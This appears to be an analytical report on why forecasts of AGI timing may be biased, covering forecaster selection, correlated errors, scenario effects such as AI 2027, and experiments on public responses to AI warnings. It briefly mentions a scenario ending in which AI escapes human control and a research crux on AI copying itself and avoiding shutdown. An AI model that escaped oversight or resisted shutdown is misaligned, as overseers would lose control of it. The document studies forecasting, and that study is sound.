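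People worried about AI have a different reason to favor early dates. If they prepare for 2028 and AGI comes in 2038, they have wasted some effort, but if they prepare for 2038 and it comes in 2028, they may have no time to do anything. This is a good reason to plan for an early arrival, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. A forecaster who treats it as evidence will report a median that is too early.

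### Selection and shared opinions

Even if every forecaster were honest, the people who study AGI would not be a representative sample of the researchers capable of studying it. Suppose that 20 of 100 capable researchers expect AGI within ten years and 80 expect it later. If half of the first group and 5% of the second decide to work on the subject, the field will contain ten people who expect AGI within ten years and four who expect it later. In a survey of the field, 71% would expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of all capable researchers.

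The samples that researchers have studied show signs of this. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed. Epoch AI's participants mostly came through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a site whose readers already follow AI closely.

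Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title in tournaments where forecasts of dramatic change were usually wrong, and this may have made them too slow to expect such change from AI.

Some people may have studied AI closely because they already expected it to matter, while others may have come to expect this through their study, so selection does not always mean bias. One could distinguish the two groups by asking people for a predicted AGI date both before they enter the field and a few years later.

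Forecasters also read and talk to one another. When Mowshowitz described the reaction to METR's report on Anthropic, he listed new forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, among others. Much of this movement was a response to one report, so several people changing their dates in the same month is weaker confirmation than it seems. If METR's estimate is wrong, many of these forecasts will be wrong too.

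The cost of shared errors can be calculated. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under two. Adding more people from the same circle therefore helps very little, but adding someone who is no more accurate and makes different mistakes can help a lot.

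### Investment as a signal

Some people prefer to watch what investors do, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Their investments show that they expect AI to be profitable. But an AI company can be very profitable without building AGI, so someone might invest heavily and still expect AGI to take decades.

Investors' opinions are not independent of the forecasts either, because investors listen to company leaders, read the same scenarios as everyone else and watch one another. If investors buy shares because they believe a leader's prediction of AGI by 2028, a forecaster who cites the share price as further evidence for that date is counting the leader's prediction twice.

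Revenue is a better signal than valuation, because customers mostly pay for what AI can do now. The two can diverge. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. But the company's valuation didn't reach $500 billion until October, whereas *AI 2027* had valuations of that size by June. A valuation of 25 times annual revenue is largely a bet on growth, so it depends heavily on what investors believe about AI.

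Investment also pays for computing power, which makes AI better. A forecaster can include that effect directly by estimating how much computing power companies will have. Counting the investment again as evidence that AGI will come early would add only the investors' opinion.

### What a motive can show

A motive to exaggerate makes someone's forecast weaker evidence, but it does not make the forecast false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is within three years of AGI, and then the company's leader announces that it is. If the leader would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to 39%. If the leader would say so 90% of the time in either case, the announcement is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 30%. The estimate should fall below 30% only if the leader is more likely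 to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

So even someone who considers the leader a pure salesman has no reason to move their date later because of the announcement. They should ignore it and look at the other evidence. When a non-expert makes a prediction, Armstrong and Sotala suggest doing this by imagining that the same argument came from somebody else, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury, and asking whether it would seem any more or less convincing.

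Motives matter more when readers have to take the evidence on trust. Statisticians have reanalysed METR's time-horizon results, so it matters little what METR's staff hoped to find. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Until outsiders can see that evidence, they have to judge the estimate partly by how much they trust both organisations.

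## How failure scenarios affect forecasters' judgment

A convincing story about AI going wrong can make a forecaster expect AGI later or earlier. The story may lead governments or companies to slow development, and a forecaster who expects this is right to give a later date. But people also tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, so a story in which AI takes off in 2027 may make early dates seem more plausible than the evidence warrants.

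### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If a slowdown is 25% likely, the overall chance is:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

The same person could truthfully publish either 60% or 47.5%. A second forecaster who agrees on everything except the chance of a slowdown, which they put at 60%, would get an overall chance of 30%. The two have the same view of the technology and differ only about how people will respond to it. So someone who thinks AI is dangerous and expects governments to notice may have a later overall date than someone who thinks it is harmless.

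The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and would rule out such AI before 2028, might lower that range to 26–49%.

Even that may be too high, because a slowdown is most likely if AI is advancing fast enough to frighten people. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them, research goes well enough to produce AGI by the end of 2028 if nobody interferes. Governments slow development in 24 of those 60, but in only one of the other 40. If every slowdown delays AGI past 2028, it arrives by then in 36 futures. Since 75 futures have no slowdown, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 without one is 36 in 75, or 48%. If nobody were able to slow AI down, the chance would be 60%.

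Either number could be labeled "assuming no slowdown". Someone who multiplied the 60% by the 75% chance of no slowdown would get 45%, but the right answer is 36%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave forecasts for development "as fast as is technically feasible", which corresponds to the 60% in this example. Their November wording could refer to either number.

### Why added detail can make an outcome seem likelier

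The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that either one happens. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters were prone to it.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. The forecasters made a similar error on a question about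 oil, and 245 students made one on a question about a flood.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

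Tversky and Kahneman think that naming a cause leads people to overestimate how likely a scenario is. People find it easier to judge how likely a suspension of diplomatic relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%, but people keep the 40% in mind and overestimate that chance.

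Another of their experiments supports this. They asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, so that one no longer helped to explain the other, the error rate fell to 29%. The chance to win money doesn't seem to help much. In a similar problem with dice, 65% of students chose the less likely sequence when they could win $25, and 62% did so when the bet was imaginary.

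A more charitable explanation of the Istanbul result is that the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic crisis that had not occurred to the others, since nobody saw both descriptions. In that case their estimate was reasonable and the 0.14% was too low. Poland was under martial law at the time, so almost all professional analysts must have known of the danger, but they still may not have thought of it when answering. The two averages are inconsistent, but the test can't show which was wrong.

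Someone who reads an AI scenario and then raises their estimate of the chance of disaster may have learned something, or the story may simply have made disaster easier to picture.

The more steps a scenario has, the further its probability falls below how likely it seems. Even if each of five steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. Multiplying can also mislead a sceptic. If each step is really 90% likely, the chance is 59%, so a sceptic who estimates every step ten points too low will nearly halve it.

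### Imagining an event

A story can have this effect without a persuasive chain of causes. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). The students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

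Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. So imagining an outcome does not always make it seem more likely, even to students with little at stake.

In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined result, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. Carroll interpreted this to mean that people judge an event likely when it comes to mind easily. If that is right, a reader whose estimate rises after reading a well-argued scenario can't assume that the arguments caused the change.

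Later experiments found similar effects for events in people's own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested. Repetition can make the effect stronger. People who work on AI risk may have pictured the same few disasters hundreds of times, and people at AI companies may have pictured success as often.

### Scenario exercises with political experts

Experts might be less swayed by scenarios than students because they have firmer opinions. Philip Tetlock, the political psychologist who later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, tested this by asking experts to imagine different ways that Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. He described the work in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

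Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, and that the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% afterwards. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the increase was larger for experts than for non-specialists, for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and for scenarios with more detail.

Scaling probabilities down proportionally until they add up to 100% makes them consistent, but it doesn't remove the effect of having imagined more scenarios for one outcome. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it doesn't. After picturing four separate routes to a break-up, the expert gives each route 20% and survival 78%, for a total of 158%. Scaling these down to 100% leaves a 51% chance of a break-up, 31 points higher than the original estimate. Forecasts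 of AI disaster may be inflated in the same way, because there are a great many stories about how one could happen.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters overall, but imagining scenarios inflated their probabilities more. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs who saw that their probabilities didn't add up to 100% tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities the exercise had produced. There was limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially the foxes'. Open-minded people may therefore need to take the most care with AI scenarios.

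### What scenarios are good for

Scenarios can still be useful. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) contrasts them with forecasting, which breaks the future into separate events and gives each a probability. When a situation has no close precedent, as with the first nuclear weapons, forecasters have little past experience on which to base those probabilities. The strategist Herman Kahn thought imagined futures could provide "ersatz experience" instead.

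AGI has no close precedent, and people can easily underweight what they have never pictured. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning the Mathematical Olympiad gold that it won three years later. Some experts also consider alternatives only when pushed. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics who had strong theoretical commitments and preferred firm explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out very differently.

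Writing a full scenario also forces a forecaster to state assumptions that a prediction like "AGI by 2030" leaves out, such as who builds it, whether a rival steals it and what the government does. Readers can then object to a particular step.

Detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but more informative. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3–12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A scenario that gives dates for its events is much more specific than either forecast, so it will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. But readers can check it piece by piece, which they can't do with a warning that AI may one day be dangerous.

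Judging by scenarios can also make people too optimistic. Tversky and Kahneman note that it makes a careful plan look too likely to succeed, because success is a single chain of probable steps, while failure can happen in many ways, each improbable, and nobody pictures them all. Someone who finds a company's plan for making superhuman AI safe convincing because each stage seems likely to work is making the same mistake as someone frightened by a vivid account of the plan's failure.

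Rewording the question can make the error less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the combination. When the question asked how many of 100 particular men fit each description, only 25% did. When students also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55, the share fell to 11%.

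Researchers could use this form to ask forecasters how many of 100 futures include a company automating its research in 2027, how many include people losing control of AI by 2030, and how many include both. Psychologists who trained forecasters for a later tournament took a similar approach. They taught the forecasters to generate new scenarios, but also to use decision trees and to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100%.

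### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027* has both the strengths and the risks of scenario writing. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

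The team members say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They first reached the "race" ending, in which AI escapes human control. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

Picturing a good outcome as well as a bad one may keep readers from overestimating the chance of disaster. It does not keep them from overestimating how likely AGI is to arrive so soon, because both endings follow from the same rapid progress in 2027. To avoid that, they would also need an equally detailed story in which progress stalls. The team did plan to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

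Lifland explained on AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to choose whatever they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government. Only the finer details, such as the AIs' exact goals, were unlikely to be right.

*AI 2027* sets its story in the year its team thought most likely, although their median forecasts were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast.

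The probability of the whole story is much lower. If its pace had a 20% chance of being right and its account of the AIs' goals had a 10–20% chance, the chance that both were right was about 2–4%, assuming that the two are independent. Every further detail lowers this chance. A reader who concludes that these particular events are likely has made the error that Tversky and Kahneman describe.

Alexander hoped the scenario would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed. The first aim is risky because the experiments show that an outcome can start to feel plausible without new evidence.

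The AI Futures Project has published a history of two authors' median forecasts for AGI, which gives mixed evidence on whether writing the story affected their views. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median moved a year later, but Lifland's moved seven years earlier, from 2038 to 2031. By November 2025, seven months after publication, Lifland's median had moved back to 2035.

Lifland's changes are consistent with a vivid story temporarily pulling his date towards it while he worked on it. But he attributes them mainly to evidence, including unexpectedly high test scores and the results of the team's own model, which later needed correcting. He also thinks that one three-year shift came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Two people's recollections aren't enough to separate these causes, but they suggest that the people around a forecaster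 may matter as much as the story.

### How newspapers read the revisions

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a clarification in response to reports that its members had pushed back their forecast dates. The project named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and said the Washington Post had made some of the same errors.

Several articles treated 2027 as a confident prediction. Inc.'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The headline also misstated the scenario, since Alexander's outline had superintelligence arriving by early 2028 and AI moving against people in 2030 at the earliest.

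Articles compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, and also with the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. That date can be far from the model's median date. Suppose two delays hold up AGI, one after the other, and each is equally likely to last one, two or nine years. If both last their median of two years, the total wait is four years. But the nine possible combinations give waits of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median wait is ten years.

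Articles also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. Lifland's own median for AGI was then the start of 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's.

The group accepts part of the blame. It had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs after the articles appeared. It had added a note about the mode to *AI 2027* in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then, many more people had probably seen the year in the title than could be reached by any explanation of it.

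These articles wrongly described a change in the forecast date as a change of mind about the danger. The forecasters still believed that superintelligence might come soon and that people should prepare for it.

### Worried and unworried forecasters

If stories of disaster distort judgment, long discussion with people who take the opposite view might correct it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed.

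The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

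| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The estimates hardly converged, and many participants said the arguments were not the reason for the small changes that occurred. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding doesn't explain the lack of convergence.

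The sceptics' estimate rose by a factor of only 1.2 after weeks of exposure to arguments for expecting disaster. In Istanbul, forecasters who saw one extra clause about Poland gave an estimate 3.4 times as high as those who didn't. This is mild evidence that experienced forecasters can consider AI disasters at length without deciding they are likely. The test is imperfect because the sceptics also heard counterarguments, and most had probably met the main scenarios before the project began.

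The worried group and the sceptics gave similar chances, 88% and 90%, that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, defined as AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the worried group's final forecasts imply a 23% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, while the sceptics' imply about 0.13%. Using the sceptics' 90% chance of arrival would raise the worried group's overall risk estimate only from 20% to 20.5%.

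Timing may still explain part of the disagreement. Two people can both give a 90% chance of AI by 2100 while one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2080. The groups were also 405 years apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world. Rosenberg and colleagues list when AI will become far more capable than people in every relevant domain as one of the main sources of disagreement. The others are how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

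Over 1,000 years the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, partly because this question covered more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. But the estimates also suggest that many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI eventually but doubted it would come this century.

Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer to one of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress mattered even less. Whether their own peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups, another sign of how much forecasters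 rely on one another.

Much of the disagreement was about where to start. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which might look like the conjunction fallacy.

However, a commenter on the post noted that the worried group's summary of its case began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". Each group could therefore accuse the other of believing an improbable story. Counting the steps in each story can't settle the disagreement, because the number depends on which outcome one treats as the default.

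### Early dates and high risk estimates

The worried group expected AI to displace humans four centuries earlier than the sceptics did, so early dates and high risk estimates went together in this project. But the organisers had picked people with opposite views of the risk, which exaggerates the link, just as comparing only very tall and very short people would exaggerate the link between height and weight. To measure it fairly, researchers would need to ask every member of a panel about both timing and risk, and choose the panel without regard to their views on either.

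A link between expecting AGI soon and worrying about its dangers would not by itself show bias. Someone who thinks that making AI safe will take 15 years should be more worried if AGI is five years away than if it is 30 years away. Someone who thinks that AI can become vastly more capable than people has a reason to expect both faster progress and greater danger. Vivid stories of AI failure could also produce the link, as could belonging to a community where both beliefs are common. Some company leaders are clear exceptions, since they expect AGI soon and welcome it. So is Toby Ord, who gives a fairly late date and still wants a moratorium on superintelligence.

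An experiment could separate the effect of stories from other influences on forecasts. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to read a detailed story of an AI disaster in 2027, an equally detailed story in which progress stalls, or neither, and then ask them all when they expect AGI. If those who read about the disaster gave earlier dates than those who read nothing, the story either made early AGI easier to imagine or gave them new information. Researchers could help distinguish the two by also asking what they had learned.

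Until someone does this, forecasters have to guess how much to allow for bias. Lifland made such an allowance in 2021, when he assumed that people interested in AI safety tended to expect AGI too soon, and his own median was about 2060. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two tests, and he now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If he is right this time, his 2021 allowance was far too large.

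## How warnings affect public expectations

Most people encounter warnings about AI in headlines, talks or dates predicted by company leaders, rather than by spending eight weeks arguing about the risk with someone who disagrees, as the participants in the 2023 project did. These warnings can change when people expect human-level AI, how likely they think it is to cause harm, how much they worry, and whether they support doing anything about it.

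These four outcomes can change independently. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may think disaster more likely without expecting human-level AI any sooner. An accountant who hears that AI could replace accountants by 2030 may accept the date but not worry, because they plan to retire before then. Researchers have run several experiments on risk estimates, worry and policy views, but they have rarely asked participants when they expect advances in AI to happen.

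### When the public expects human-level AI

Pollsters seldom ask people when they expect advances in AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on one of the few surveys that did, conducted in Sweden. Researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 (25%) replied between June and October 2024. The survey asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and whether it would lead to superintelligent machines that humans cannot control. Those who answered yes to a question then chose a time period in which they expected it to happen.

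| When | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligence beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The 72% who answered "never" were probably less certain than their answer implies. The first question offered only "will" and "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have had to choose "will not". The milestone is also close to full automation of labour, which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

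Among respondents who did expect AI to do every job, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. Fewer than a fifth of them chose more than 20 years, although the paper's abstract gives that as the respondents' projection.

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job. A person can consistently expect the first without the second, perhaps because they think a superintelligence would still be bad at some jobs, such as hairdressing. But many respondents may have answered each question according to what it brought to mind, without comparing the two.

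The polling firm Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year before. Only about 20% of the Swedes expected AI to do all types of jobs within 15 years, which is nearly the same deadline. The countries may differ, but the wording may also explain the gap. People might think a clever chatbot has "human-level intelligence", while "all types of jobs" includes physical work such as plumbing. A similar change of wording shifted AI researchers' forecasts by 69 years.

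LEAP avoids this problem by asking the public and experts the same questions. Its public group expects slower progress than its experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 37% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58% of experts. So people can be more pessimistic about AI than experts are and still expect it to develop more slowly.

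### Fear, pace and daily worry

Many Americans tell pollsters that an AI catastrophe is likely. In a poll described in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 53% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. But 61% also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% of respondents must have called the last two outcomes both likely, since the percentages add up to 124%.

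Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, because "somewhat likely" could mean a 30% chance. But they show that such polls can't be read as probabilities. When Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not", only 34% expected AI to escape human control.

Polls about the pace of AI agree more closely. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the share who thought the pace was about right as 27%.

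In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported that 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about right", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Pew had the larger sample, with 5,119 adults, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three opinions. If the two samples held similar views, most of Pew's unsure respondents would have said "about right" or "too slowly" had they chosen an opinion.

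Someone who thinks human-level AI is 50 years away could still say AI is advancing "too fast" because of chatbots in schools or a data centre down the road. The answer may also depend on politics. In a late May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll four months later, the shares were 76% and 54%. The pollsters and wording differ, but Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. That would change their answer about the pace without changing when they expect human-level AI.

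Worry is more common than excitement but is often mild. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. For *Pulse 2024*, Jamie E and Moss (2024) asked 4,890 American adults how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 60% said not at all or only a little, while 3% said nearly all the time. Worry may have grown in the two years between the surveys, but people can say in a poll that AI may end humanity and still rarely think about it.

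### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest test of catastrophe warnings is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

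Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

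The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one step and the rest not moving. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

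The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as some critics say. The evidence for this was inconsistent. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Participants in that experiment also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

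The rise in this belief is hard to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could raise their answer because they now thought AI would become more powerful, even if they didn't think anyone would let it do damage. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after their first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. But their main text doesn't estimate how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of catastrophe within ten years.

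Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the sample by gender and ideology, but it wasn't representative of either country. This matters more for the average level of concern than for the difference between randomly assigned groups.

### Warnings with a date

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closest to testing whether a published timeline changes what people expect. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups read a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), while the control group read no timeline.

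The group that read about 2026 was not the most worried, even though a danger might be expected to feel more pressing when it is closer in time. Earlier dates did not generally increase concern about job loss, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading any of the texts increased concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

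UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. The result could also be due to chance, since comparing several groups on several questions will sometimes produce a significant result even when there is no real effect.

Participants also estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs. They predicted somewhat earlier automation after reading about AI's rapid development, but the dates attributed to experts, such as 2026, did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses.

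The result is good evidence against a large effect of the date, but the experiment might have missed a modest one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups that size, a true difference of five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not.

Many people may also have already believed that AI threatens jobs. In a survey of Americans, Germans and Italians in late 2024, 66% expected AI to reduce employment. By March 2026, 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In early 2024, a warning about 2026 could also sound absurd. AI has advanced so much since then that the same warning about 2028 might sound less absurd now.

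### An evening at Harvard

A talk gives people much more to consider than five headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35 and took questions from the audience.

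*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at the start and end of the evening. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys, and their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

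The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. People chose from only seven ranges, so a few of them crossing a boundary could move the median by a whole range, even if their estimates rose by less than 20 points. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
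|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All nine people in the first row who changed their estimate raised it. If each had been as likely to lower it as raise it, all nine would have raised it only once in 512 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But there was no control group, so the figures can't show what caused the change. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Some might have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about the subject, whatever the speaker had said. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have been less impressed than those who answered both.

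The audience was far from typical even before the talk. Its median estimate was about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher gave 5% in 2023 when asked a similar question without the assumption about companies. Of the audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

Soares also had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study describes most of these limits and includes enough detail to show how small the groups were. The "expert" row, for example, is based on two people who changed their minds. The results show that risk estimates can rise after a talk among people who chose to attend it, but reveal little about how it would affect anyone else.

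### Getting people to act

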